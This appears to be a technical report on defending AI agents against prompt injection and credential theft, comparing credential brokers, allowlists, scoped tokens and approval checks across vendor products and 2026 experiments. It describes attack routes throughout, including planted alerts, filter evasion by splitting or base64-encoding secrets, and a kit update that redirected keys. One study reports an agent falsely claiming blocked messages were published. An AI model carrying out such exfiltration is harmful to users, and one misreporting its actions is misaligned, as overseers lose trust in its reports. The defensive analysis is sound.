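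A credential broker is a proxy that holds the real credential and adds it to approved requests, while the agent has only a placeholder.

### From placeholder to real key

Suppose the operations agent runs in a sandbox and opens tickets at the hosted tracker, `api.tracker.example`, which accepts only a fixed API key. A request through a broker takes the following path.

1. An operator stores the real key with the broker, outside the sandbox, along with a rule that the key may go only to `api.tracker.example`.
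2. The operator puts a placeholder, a random string that means nothing to the tracker, in the environment variable where the agent's software expects the key.
3. The software builds its request as usual, with the placeholder in the `Authorization` header.
4. The broker receives the request, decrypts it (TLS termination) and checks the host name against the allowlist.
5. The broker finds the key that belongs to the placeholder and compares the destination with that key's rule.
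6. If they match, the broker swaps in the real key, opens its own encrypted connection to the tracker, and forwards the request.

The request leaves the sandbox like this:

```
POST /api/issues HTTP/1.1
Host: api.tracker.example
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-7f3a91
```

It reaches the tracker like this:

```
POST /api/issues HTTP/1.1
Host: api.tracker.example
Authorization: Bearer REAL-TRACKER-KEY
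```

Step 5 ties the credential to a particular service on the allowlist. The allowlist also permits connections to the monitoring service, but the tracker's key should not be sent there.

| Where the placeholder goes | Allowlist | The key's rule | What arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tracker | Permits | Matches | The real key |
| The monitoring service | Permits | Doesn't match | At most, the placeholder |
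| `attacker.example` | Refuses | Not reached | Nothing |
| The tracker, from the attacker's own machine | Not involved | Not involved | The placeholder, which the tracker rejects |

Software that bypasses the broker still has only the placeholder, not the credential. But it may find a different key elsewhere on the machine, so *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), an individual draft that expired in September, recommends blocking direct connections to the services behind the broker.

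The tracker still receives the real key, so the company still needs a separate key for each service, or tokens with a restricted audience.

Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* lists Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain among the companies that use this pattern, though Infisical sells a broker itself. TRM Labs, which built a broker for its own use, argues for assuming that the sandbox will eventually fail and therefore never putting the credential inside it.

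### Masking in Claude Code

By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most files on the computer, including those that hold credentials. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of secrets to protect, so the user or an administrator has to name each file and environment variable and choose a mode for it. In deny mode, commands can't read the file, and Claude Code removes the variable before each command starts. In mask mode, commands see a placeholder that Claude Code creates for that session, and the sandbox's proxy substitutes the real value in outgoing requests.

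Masking works only if the proxy decrypts traffic, which requires an experimental setting. If nobody turns it on, the placeholder reaches the server unchanged and the login fails. A security feature should fail this way, because the user notices and no secret leaks.

Each masked secret can have an `injectHosts` list, which names the hosts that may receive the real value. Every host on it must also be on the domain allowlist. If the list is missing, the proxy in most cases releases the secret to every allowed host. In one of Anthropic's examples, a GitHub token goes only to `api.github.com`, while a token for the npm package registry has no list and can go to any allowed host.

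That default removes much of the protection a broker is meant to provide. If the operations agent's tracker key has no `injectHosts`, a planted alert could get the agent to send the placeholder to any other approved service, and the proxy would insert the real key. If the allowlist includes GitHub or Google Forms, the attacker might be able to read the key there. Anyone who uses masking should set `injectHosts` for every secret.

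The proxy could also expose the key, depending on which part of the request it changes. Anthropic says the substitution happens "inside request contents". If that includes the body, a hijacked agent could write the placeholder into a ticket's description, and the proxy would replace it with the real key. The company can test this by masking a worthless value and submitting a ticket that contains its placeholder.

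Requests to AWS need special treatment because they never contain the secret key. The client uses the key to compute a signature over the request, and AWS repeats the calculation to check it. If the client signs with a placeholder, the signature is wrong, and the proxy can't fix it by substituting text. Claude Code's proxy instead detects the placeholder for the access key ID, which does appear in the request, and signs the request again with the real values. Users therefore have to mask both the ID and the secret. If they mask only the secret, the proxy doesn't detect the request and AWS rejects it.

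The proxy can't recompute signatures for streaming uploads, presigned URLs (links that carry their own signature), or requests that use SigV4A, a variant of the signing scheme. It refuses such requests if a client signed them with a placeholder. This shouldn't affect the operations agent, because restarting a server takes a short, ordinary request.

Masking a file is less predictable. On Linux, commands read a copy with the placeholder in it, but on macOS they can't read the file at all, so a tool that logs in with that file stops working. A user can mask part of a file by giving a pattern that matches the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the file unmasked on Linux, and commands can read the real key. Anthropic recommends deny mode when the file might contain a secret that the pattern misses.

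Claude Code ignores masking settings in a code repository's files, so a repository can't turn masking on or choose the destinations. The bigger gap for the operations agent is that neither masking nor the sandbox's allowlist covers local MCP servers, which hold their real keys.

### Keys on the host in Docker's sandboxes

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a broker that comes with a list of destinations for each common service. The broker is a proxy that runs on the developer's machine, outside the sandbox. It keeps keys in the operating system's keychain or, on Linux machines without one, in a file protected only by file permissions. A developer can also store a reference to a secret in 1Password or AWS Secrets Manager, and the host then fetches the value when the proxy needs it.

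Docker's defaults let a key for the model provider Mistral go only to `api.mistral.ai`, but a GitHub token can go to six hosts, including `gist.github.com`, where anyone can publish text. These defaults are still much narrower than releasing a secret to every host on the allowlist, but they don't limit what the token can do. Docker's suggested GitHub set-up uses the token from the developer's own command-line login, so the agent gets all of that token's rights.

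The proxy adds credentials only to HTTPS requests. Plain HTTP has no certificate to check, so anyone who could redirect the connection would receive the credentials.

Services outside the built-in list need either a "custom secret", which works much like Claude Code's masking, or a kit. A kit is a packaged agent configuration, often written by a third party, that lists the services it uses, the hosts that should receive each key, and the header that should carry it. The developer supplies the key and approves the hosts.

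Until a few days ago, the proxy didn't enforce that approval. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, published by Peyton Kennedy on 30 November 2026, reports the flaw.

1. A developer installs a third-party kit and approves its use of, say, their Anthropic key at Anthropic's own host. Docker records the approval.
2. The kit's author publishes an update that names the same service but a different host, one that the author controls.
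3. The developer runs the updated kit. The proxy follows the kit's new rule, attaches the real key, and sends it to the attacker.

Docker "recorded approved credential destinations but did not enforce them", according to the CVE record reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026). The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 until it was fixed in 0.55.0. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the flaw covered 13 services and that the security logs didn't show that the proxy had added a key.

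The record gives the flaw a rating of 5.6 out of 10, partly because the developer must first approve the service and later launch the altered kit. People who use third-party kits routinely do both, so the rating seems low for them. The key never entered the sandbox during the attack, but keeping it out didn't help because the proxy let the party it was supposed to restrict specify the destinations.

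Any company that relies on a broker can test for this fault by storing a worthless key, approving it for one host, changing the configuration to point at its own server, and checking what arrives there.

### GitHub's separate containers and staged writes

GitHub Agentic Workflows run agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automating work on code repositories. Everything in an Action normally shares one virtual machine, where any process can read keys from environment variables and configuration files. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains how the company split this machine into containers so that the agent has no keys.

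| Container | What it holds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | No keys | Runs the agent and its commands |
| Firewall | The domain allowlist | Forwards web traffic to permitted domains |
| API proxy | The model provider's key | Passes calls to the model |
| MCP gateway | The tool servers' keys | Starts MCP servers and passes tool calls to them |

Coding agents need compilers and other programs from the host, so GitHub lets the agent see much of the host's file system and hides selected paths by mounting empty directories over them. A key in a path that isn't covered would presumably still be readable.

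GitHub also restricts what the agent can do with the access it has. The agent can read issues and code through an MCP server, but it can't change anything directly. To open a pull request or post a comment, it submits the proposed change to a second server, which stores it. After the agent exits, ordinary software checks the stored changes. It rejects types of change that the workflow's author didn't allow, limits the number of changes (for example, to three pull requests per run), and removes secrets and unwanted links. After these checks, a separate job with its own write permission carries out the changes.

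GitHub's *Security Architecture* adds another AI agent to check the proposed changes for leaked secrets and malicious code. The checking agent uses the same kind of model as the agent that proposed the changes, so text that deceives one might deceive the other. But the checking agent can only pass or fail the changes, and the fixed limits still apply.

This design suits work that can wait. The operations agent could stage its tickets the same way, and a flood of false ones would stop at the limit. It couldn't stage restarts, because it has to see whether a server came back up before deciding on the next step.

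### What a hijacked agent can still do

A broker has no way to check why an agent made a request, so it adds the key to a hijacked agent's requests too. In the *Caging the Agents* design, a small proxy runs beside each agent, and an attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but doesn't get the raw keys. GitHub warns that its API proxy doesn't authenticate callers inside the agent's container, so any program there can use the model key through it.

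The attacker can't take the key away, so they have to work through the sandbox and lose access when it ends. The thieves who took Drift's tokens used them weeks later, which they couldn't have done with placeholders. Every request also passes through a point where the company can log and limit it. The proxy in *Caging the Agents* enforces limits on request rates, destinations and sizes. To limit other misuse, the company has to rely on keys with narrow permissions, path rules, and staged writes where they fit.

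When an agent serves several people, the broker must also use the right person's credential, or it becomes another confused deputy. *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (Posta, 2026) describes a gateway that stores each token under both the user and the service, so that one engineer's request can't use another's GitHub account.

### Keys that come back in a reply

Infisical's *How Agent Vault Works* demonstrates its broker with Postman Echo, a public service that sends back whatever it receives. When Claude called the service directly, the reply contained the placeholder credential. When the same request went through the broker, the reply contained the real one. This shows, as Infisical says, that the swap works, but the reply also exposed the real credential to the agent.

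Binding the secret to its own service prevents this leak, because an echo service would not be on the list. The tracker itself might still repeat a request's headers in an error message or on a debugging page. Docker therefore searches replies for custom secrets that its proxy has inserted, and hides them before passing the replies on. It recognises a secret in its original form and in three common encodings.

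Docker says that the filter can't guarantee secrecy. It doesn't read WebSocket messages, and it would miss a secret that the service split across two fields. It also doesn't apply to keys for the built-in services. A company that brokers a key for a less common service should check whether any of that service's endpoints echo requests back, and block those endpoints by path.

### Databases, SSH and other poor fits

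Brokers work best when the secret is text in an HTTP header. Like any proxy that decrypts traffic, they fail when the client uses certificate pinning. They also don't work with most database drivers, which ignore proxy settings. Anthropic suggests running commands that need such a driver outside Claude Code's sandbox, but those commands can then read the real password that the broker was meant to hide.

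The operations agent would be better served by a small tool server outside the sandbox that holds the database password and offers only the two or three queries the agent needs. This server is also a broker, but it handles whole operations instead of headers.

SSH has long supported this through a program called an SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents), which keeps the private key and signs login requests for other programs. Docker forwards the developer's SSH agent into the sandbox by default, although kits in its newest format have to request it. Software in the sandbox can request signatures but can't copy the key. A hijacked AI agent could also request signatures, and they would work at any permitted server that accepts the key, so the company should load a key made for this AI agent instead of the developer's own.

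### A more valuable target

A broker may let an attacker steal many keys through one intrusion, instead of needing a separate intrusion for each. Hartman cites the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for many AI providers, in which criminals put credential-stealing code into its published packages. Hartman gives an estimate of more than 300 GB of stolen data, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities, and rates a compromise of the broker as the only critical threat to the design. Drift was in a similar position to LiteLLM.

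Hartman's main remedy is to split the broker in two. One part approves or rejects requests and has no access to keys. The other delivers credentials and acts only on a signed approval, fetching each key from a vault when needed and erasing it immediately afterwards. The key must still exist in memory for a moment, and Hartman accepts that this risk cannot be removed.

Posta, whose company sells a gateway of this kind, acknowledges that its token database is a "high-value target". The plan is to encrypt the tokens so that the component that stores them can't decrypt them by itself.

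A smaller company can get much of the benefit by dividing the keys instead of the broker, so that each agent has its own broker with only that agent's keys. An attacker who takes over the operations agent's broker then gets three keys instead of the whole company's. Docker makes a stored key available to all of a developer's sandboxes by default, but the developer can restrict it to one.

### Keys the attacker supplies

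The attack on Claude Cowork used the attacker's own API key. Whether a broker stops an attack like this depends on what the broker does with a credential it didn't issue.

Claude Code's masking and Docker's custom secrets work by replacing a placeholder, so a request that contains the attacker's key instead would presumably pass through unchanged. For built-in services, Docker overwrites the login header whatever it contains, so the developer's key should replace the attacker's and the upload should go to the developer's own account. That works only if the developer has stored a key for the service and the attacker's request uses the header that Docker overwrites. NVIDIA's OpenShell goes further for calls to the model, because its router strips any credentials the sandbox supplies and adds its own.

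Stripping is the safest rule for any shared service on the allowlist, including the operations agent's cloud API. It breaks tasks that legitimately use a second account, but few agents need one.

### Short-lived tokens for the agent itself

The company can give the agent a real token that soon expires instead of hiding a long-lived key from it. To get the token, the agent must prove what it is without using a stored secret. Engineers call this workload identity, where a workload is a running program rather than a person.

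1. The platform that runs the agent checks evidence about the process, such as which machine it is on and which program it is. This is attestation.
2. The platform issues a short-lived identity document. In SPIFFE, an open standard for this, the document is a certificate or signed token with a name such as `spiffe://example.com/operations-agent`.
3. The agent exchanges the document for a token that works at one service with limited rights.
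4. When the token expires, the agent repeats the process.

*AI Identity* (2026) notes that Vault, a widely used secret manager, now accepts SPIFFE documents directly, so an agent needs no initial password to fetch its other secrets. An Internet Engineering Task Force draft, summarised in API Evangelist's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, proposes treating all AI agents as workloads and combining existing standards instead of inventing a new one. The draft has no formal standing yet and expires this month. According to TechStackups, letting tokens expire replaces cancelling them, which is hard to do reliably across many services.

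The weakness is that the agent's code can reach a real credential. Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, reports on two flaws that BeyondTrust found in Amazon's toolkit for AgentCore. A malicious package name could run commands inside the Code Interpreter's sandbox. If the customer had given the interpreter a role, those commands could obtain the role's temporary AWS credentials without escaping the sandbox. The credentials expire, but that offers little protection against a script that uses them immediately. Amazon's first fix could be bypassed, and a release in July closed the gap.

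Key binding would also help. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the private key in hardware, using a separate credential for each service, and having a person approve individual actions.

### Choosing between them

Hartman recommends short-lived, key-bound tokens wherever a service supports them, and a proxy elsewhere. Posta would reverse that order for most companies, because key binding protects nothing unless the receiving service checks it. Services don't make this check for GitHub's personal tokens, ordinary API keys or most tokens for online business software. Posta has a product to sell, but a company can verify the point for each service it uses. The two disagree less than it seems, since Hartman also recommends a proxy for services that don't support key binding.

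| | Broker with a placeholder | Short-lived token held by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief gets from the sandbox | A string that is useless outside it | A real token, until it expires |
| Which services it works with | Most that accept a key over HTTP | Those that issue short-lived tokens |
| Path of each request | Through the broker | Direct to the service |
| Other protocols | Poor fit | Works if the service accepts the token |

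The operations agent's tracker offers only a fixed key, so a broker is the clear choice there. The cloud provider issues short-lived credentials, which the company can combine with a broker. The broker obtains a temporary credential that permits only restarts of certain servers, and signs the agent's requests with it. A hijacked agent then has no credential to copy, and someone who breaks into the broker finds a cloud credential that soon expires, though they could request new ones for as long as they had access. Giving the agent a short-lived token makes more sense when the traffic can't pass through a broker, as with large streaming uploads, or when the agent sends so much data that the proxy would slow it down.

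## How well do these controls work together, and what do they cost?

The table below compares the controls against seven attacks on the operations agent. It assumes that each control works as designed, with an allowlist of exact names enforced at a proxy that the agent can't bypass, and a broker that releases each key only to its own service. The entries follow from how the controls work, and only a few have been tested in experiments.

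| Attack | Domain allowlist | Address check with pinning | Host and Origin checks | Per-service credential | Credential broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to an unknown host | Stops: the name isn't listed | No effect: the address is public | No effect: the request is outgoing | No effect: the attacker's server needs no credential | Reduces: the agent has no real keys to upload |
| Upload to a shared host | No effect: the name is listed | No effect: the address is right | No effect: the request is outgoing | No effect: the attacker can supply a key | Reduces: it can strip the attacker's key |
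| Request to the metadata service | Reduces: an approved name may still lead there | Stops: the address is forbidden | No effect: the request is outgoing | No effect: the service hands out a new credential | No effect: that credential doesn't come from the broker |
| Hostile web page calls a local tool server | No effect: the traffic bypasses the proxy | No effect: the request is incoming | Stops: the headers show the wrong site | Stops, if the local server requires a token | No effect: the server's own calls still get the key |
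| Replay at another service | No effect: the thief uses another machine | No effect: the thief uses another machine | No effect: the thief can set any header | Stops: the token is for a different service | Reduces: the agent can't leak the key, but the first service can |
| Theft and reuse at the same service | Reduces: a stolen key has fewer ways out | No effect: the address is right | No effect: the thief can set any header | No effect: the service is the right one | Reduces: the agent has no key to steal |
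| Harmful use of a permitted action | No effect: the name is listed | No effect: the address is right | No effect: the request is outgoing | Reduces, if its scope is narrow | No effect: it adds the key as usual |

The controls in the table hardly overlap, so the company can't drop one because it has another. None of them fully stops an upload to a shared host, the reuse of a stolen key at the service it was issued for, or the misuse of a permitted action. Key binding would help with stolen keys where the service supports it.

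### Experiments that isolate the host list

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues built COBRA, a defence for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing (*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, 2026). One model writes a complete plan from the user's request before seeing any web page. A second model reads the screen and carries out the steps, but can't change the plan. Since the planner can't know what the pages will say, the plan has branches, such as "buy the item if it costs less than $50". An attacker who controls part of a page can push the agent into a harmful branch without giving it any instruction. COBRA therefore attaches limits to each branch, and proxies check every outgoing HTTP request and MCP call against those limits.

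The team's benchmark, STEER-Bench, has 101 tasks and 199 attack cases. GPT-5 wrote the plans, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, read the screen. No attack succeeded against COBRA, which preserved 97% of task success in runs without an attack. When the researchers turned off the protection that each case was designed to test, 174 of the 199 attacks succeeded. Of the 74 attacks that other agents could also face, 67 succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 against CaMeL-NOVA, which separates planning from reading but doesn't limit requests in this way.

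The researchers designed STEER-Bench around COBRA's own protections, so a perfect score there is weaker evidence than results on other people's benchmarks. Two of those also isolate the host list:

- **OS-Harm.** The researchers told an agent to obey 21 injected instructions that led to unauthorised web requests. All 21 requests succeeded without the proxy. With a list of permitted hosts, the proxy blocked all 21 and let the corresponding legitimate requests through.
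- **WASP.** Of 19 attacks, the host list blocked the five that went to another domain. The other 14 used a host that the user's task needed, and all of them succeeded. When COBRA also had a list of permitted operations for each site, it blocked all 19 without losing any legitimate tasks.

In one WASP case, the user asked the agent to comment on a GitLab issue, but injected text made it add a deploy key, which gives its holder access to a repository. Both requests went to the same host. Two other WASP attacks changed only the meaning of a comment the agent was allowed to post, so no rule about hosts or operations could catch them.

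Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, compared a host list with instructions to the model. Their agent, which used the small model Qwen2.5 7B, summarised web pages with hidden text asking it to send an API key to an outside server. The researchers ran each defence 30 times:

| Defence | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 100% |
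| Warning and markers | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 0% |

In every run with the allowlist, the agent still tried to send the data and the filter blocked it. That result was almost certain in advance, because the attacker's domain wasn't on the list. The study didn't test shared hosts or DNS lookups, and it didn't report how many summaries the agent completed under each defence. Its most useful finding may be that users wouldn't have noticed the theft. Across 480 runs without these defences, the agent sent data out in 88%, and its final answer looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks.

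### Refused by the model or blocked by software

An attack can fail because software blocked it or because the model refused. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) told these apart by recording the traffic between agents and their models. The attacker posed as another agent and asked the target to install a small program, which would then send files directly to the attacker. Han ran three versions of this attack 20 times against each of 15 combinations of agent software and model.

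| Outcome | Share of 900 runs |
|---|---|
| The model refused | 50.1% |
| The model began, then stopped by itself | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent's software blocked the attack | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 27.0% |

The 9.1% makes the software look weaker than it was, because in most runs the model had already refused. The software blocked 82 of the 325 runs where the model fully complied, or about a quarter, which is still a poor result for a last line of defence. However, the blocks Han names were limits on files and commands, not on the network. A default-deny firewall around the whole machine might have cut the installed program off from the attacker, but Han didn't test one.

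The attack's success rate depended heavily on the agent software. With the same five Chinese models, the attack succeeded in 12% of runs with Hermes, 24% with OpenClaw and 45% with Claude Code. Hermes gave the model a label marking the sender as untrusted, and Han's follow-up tests suggest that such labels help. Han tuned the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes, so these percentages don't estimate how often a real attacker would succeed.

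The TicketOracle experiments did not test a network allowlist or an address check. But Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the administrative interface require a login rather than trust every request from its own machine. This remedy would have worked with any of their models.

### Safety against finished work

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) comes closest to testing a combination of controls. Singh and Srinivasa tested a coding agent, running on a local Gemma 4 model, on 18 tasks with planted instructions and 12 harmless tasks. They ran each task twice under each of five set-ups. A guard checked the destination of each proposed request, and a sandbox removed all network access. In the last two set-ups, software outside the sandbox sent the requests that the guard had approved.

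| Set-up | Harmful outcomes under attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard only | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox with no network | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard and sandbox, with approved uploads | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a search for secrets in uploads | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

Removing network access prevented all the harm, but every harmless task that needed the network failed. Allowing uploads to an approved service made those tasks work again, but it also let the agent send secrets to that service. The scan for secrets checked for complete lines from the secrets file, such as `NAME=value`, so an attack that sent the value alone got through both times. In a separate test, a secret encoded as base64, a common way to write data as plain text, also got through.

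Lan and colleagues found another way past such searches. They had the agent split a secret into four parts and send each separately. The first request then contained sensitive data in 26% of runs, down from 97%, so a filter that examines one request at a time would miss much of the theft. The extra steps also made the attack fail more often.

Singh and Srinivasa then tried the reverse approach, in which the outside software sends only messages that match a fixed template. This blocked both attacks, but also both legitimate uploads, because the agent had written a line break as a backslash and the letter n. A more tolerant template allowed both uploads and still blocked both attacks. They tested each version only a handful of times, and designed the second after seeing the first fail.

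Each time the strict template blocked a request, the agent reported that it had published the message. The company should therefore use the proxy's log, not the agent's reports, to identify blocked requests.

A template would suit the operations agent's restart requests, which need little more than a server's name, but not tickets, because their descriptions are free text.

### The same request with different credentials

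Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured the effect of giving an agent a narrower credential. A model may choose a different action on each run, which makes separate runs unreliable to compare, so Hagverdiyev recorded the model's request once and sent it with each of four kinds of authorisation. The experiment used five local models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments.

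With a broad token, the service carried out a harmful request in 8.9% of valid decisions for Qwen3 4B and 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, with the other three models in between. A token limited to the task's actions and resources reduced this to zero for every model, and the service never refused a permitted request. The models chose the same harmful actions with both tokens, so the whole difference came from the service's refusals.

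Hagverdiyev says a correct scope check should produce this zero. The researcher wrote the scopes by hand for each task, which would be much harder for a company with hundreds of different tasks. The study didn't measure whether the agents finished their work correctly.

All four conditions, including the broad one, used tokens with an audience, so the experiment measures the effect of scope but not the effect of audience. Adding key binding made no difference to the harmful requests, because a hijacked agent still holds its own key. In separate checks of stolen and altered credentials, key binding worked in all eight cases.

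None of these experiments measures the effect of address pinning or token-audience checks separately. The replay test in *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) checks for unusual request patterns, not for a token issued to another service. None of the experiments combines an allowlist, pinning and per-service credentials in one agent.

The missing experiments matter less for a single product, because a company can test its controls directly. For example, a correct audience check refuses the wrong token every time, and the company can confirm this with one request. But direct tests don't measure how often attackers would try each route, or how often the controls fail once people have to maintain them.

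### What the controls cost

**Blocked work** is probably the biggest drawback. Half of the harmless tasks failed in Singh and Srinivasa's sandbox with no network, though they had chosen tasks that would use the network. Coding agents often can't install software, since each package may depend on others from several sites. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sandboxes that send package requests to internal mirrors, which are copies of the public registries. A read-only mirror also removes the risk that an agent publishes private data as a package, but someone has to run it and keep it current. Beam's sandboxes also decrypt traffic, which causes the same certificate set-up and pinning problems as in OpenShell.

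**Approval prompts** are the one burden that a boundary can reduce. Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts in its internal use of file and network sandboxing together, so the figure doesn't show the effect of an allowlist alone. A company whose agent often needs new hosts would probably see a smaller reduction. Lan and colleagues argue that asking about every network request defeats much of the purpose of an agent, and that users often can't judge the requests. In their own attack, for example, they described the theft as a connectivity check.

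**Latency** looks small where researchers measured it. In Hagverdiyev's tests, a request took about 2 milliseconds with either a broad or a scoped token, and 14 to 24 milliseconds when a separate program decided whether to allow it. A model usually takes far longer to choose its next action. The tests ran locally and left out the time needed to issue tokens. None of the experiments measured the delay from a proxy that decrypts traffic.

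Changing how the agent plans reduces task completion more than checking its requests does. On 361 computer tasks, Zingrillo and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. The planner has to anticipate screens it hasn't seen, and many plans fail when it guesses wrong. The small UI-TARS model completed 23.5% alone and 36.8% with GPT-5 planning for it, but some of that gain may come from adding a much stronger model.

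More detailed rules need more **upkeep**. A list of hosts may need only a few changes a year, but a list of permitted operations can become outdated whenever a site changes. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program that explores a website and drafts such a list. Its drafts covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks on public websites and 18 of 26 on a copy of Reddit. A person has to review each draft, and COBRA requires new approval if anything in an approved list changes.

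*ceLLMate* (2025), which describes the request filter that COBRA adapted, raises a related trade-off about where to put the filter. It can go in a browser extension, in the browser's own code, or outside the browser. An extension is easy to install, but its guarantees hold only if no other privileged extension interferes with the same requests.

**Pressure to add exceptions** is the hardest cost to measure, and none of these studies follows an allowlist over months of use. Singh and Srinivasa's results show this pressure on a small scale. Their safest set-up failed at half of the harmless work. The obvious repair was to allow uploads to one approved service, but 4 of 36 attack runs then caused harm. An operator under a deadline would probably add that exception without knowing the risk. The company could record an owner and an expiry date for each exception, so that someone must reconsider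 whether the agent still needs it.

### The dispute over permitted actions

A planted alert can still lead the operations agent to restart a healthy production database, because restarts are permitted. Security engineers disagree about whether fixed limits are enough for such cases, or whether the system also has to track where the agent's information came from or ask a person.

Vardanyan prefers specialised tools with limits in code to an agent that can browse anywhere, because defences that try to detect attacks make them less likely to succeed but don't eliminate them. Anthropic's article on sandboxing goes further and says that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". That claim is too strong for a sandbox whose allowlist includes a shared service, as the attack on Claude Cowork later showed.

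There is good evidence that fixed rules prevent most harmful actions. Singh and Srinivasa cite results for Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules. On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, but it also lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 79.4% to 76.3%.

Such rules still allow some attacks. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policy into automatic checks on tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the checks cut the attack success rate measured by the benchmark from about 45% to zero. But injected instructions still diverted payments to payees the user already knew, which the benchmark didn't count. In nine runs of the office tasks, the agent deleted things on an attacker's orders. In another case, it emailed passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, because the policy didn't forbid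 it.

Hagverdiyev saw a milder example in a pilot test, where an agent made the same legitimate payment twice. A fixed rule can prevent some of these repetitions. *ceLLMate* lets a user or administrator cap the number of requests of a given kind, which would also stop a hijacked operations agent from restarting every server in turn. But the cap would still allow the first restart, whether or not it was justified.

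Lan and colleagues want systems to mark everything from a web page as untrusted and track it into later tool calls. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a system that does this and also tracks refusals, which can leak information. If an agent asks for a protected file and gets "permission denied", it learns that the file exists and can pass this on through a permitted tool. Chinaei's system blocked three attacks that a simpler tracker missed, and each decision took less than a millisecond. Chinaei devised all three attacks, so they illustrate the idea but don't measure how often the system would succeed. The system treats the next call after a refusal as suspect, so it may block harmless actions.

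Tracking can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. According to Singh and Srinivasa, CaMeL, a design that controls how untrusted data can influence actions, solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. A strict tracker would also flag the operations agent's justified restarts as readily as malicious ones, because the agent's job is to act on alerts, which are untrusted. Something else has to decide which restarts are allowed.

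In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested one answer on agents that closely resemble the operations agent. They planted 80 attacks in tickets, alerts, logs and similar texts, many with fake approvals or emergencies, and ran them on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They also included ten genuine, approved changes to see whether each defence let them through.

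| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 30 of 30 |
| A second model call that judges the action | 10.0% | Not tested |
| A ban on the tool that changes configurations | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| A check against the approval record | 0% | 30 of 30 |

The last defence allowed a change only if a separate system held an approval for that tool, device and exact change, and the maintenance window was open. A statement in a ticket that a manager had approved the change had no effect. The attackers in the experiment couldn't alter the approval records, so the zero result depends on protecting those records. Each test also covered only one action, and a longer task would give an attacker more chances.

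This defence combines ideas from both sides of the dispute. The check is a fixed rule, but it enforces a decision that a person can make in advance, with time to think, instead of at a prompt in the middle of a task. It works less well in an emergency, when nobody has given approval yet.

Official guidance favours this approach. Shayoni and colleagues cite 2020 publications on the security controls of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and on zero trust, the principle that a program should not be trusted just because it is inside a network, though these publications predate today's agents. As they summarise it, this guidance calls for explicit authorisation, audited changes, and checks on who is acting, on what and under which conditions. The Model Context Protocol also sets a fixed limit on identity, since each server must reject tokens issued for another service. Neither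 the guidance nor the protocol requires software to track data through a model.

The company could let the operations agent open tickets freely, up to an hourly limit, because a false ticket is easy to close. Before restarting an ordinary web server, the tool could query the monitoring service directly to confirm that the server has failed. An attacker who can only plant text can't fake that confirmation. Restarting the production database could require an approval record or a person's consent. If such requests come only a few times a month, the approver is more likely to read them.
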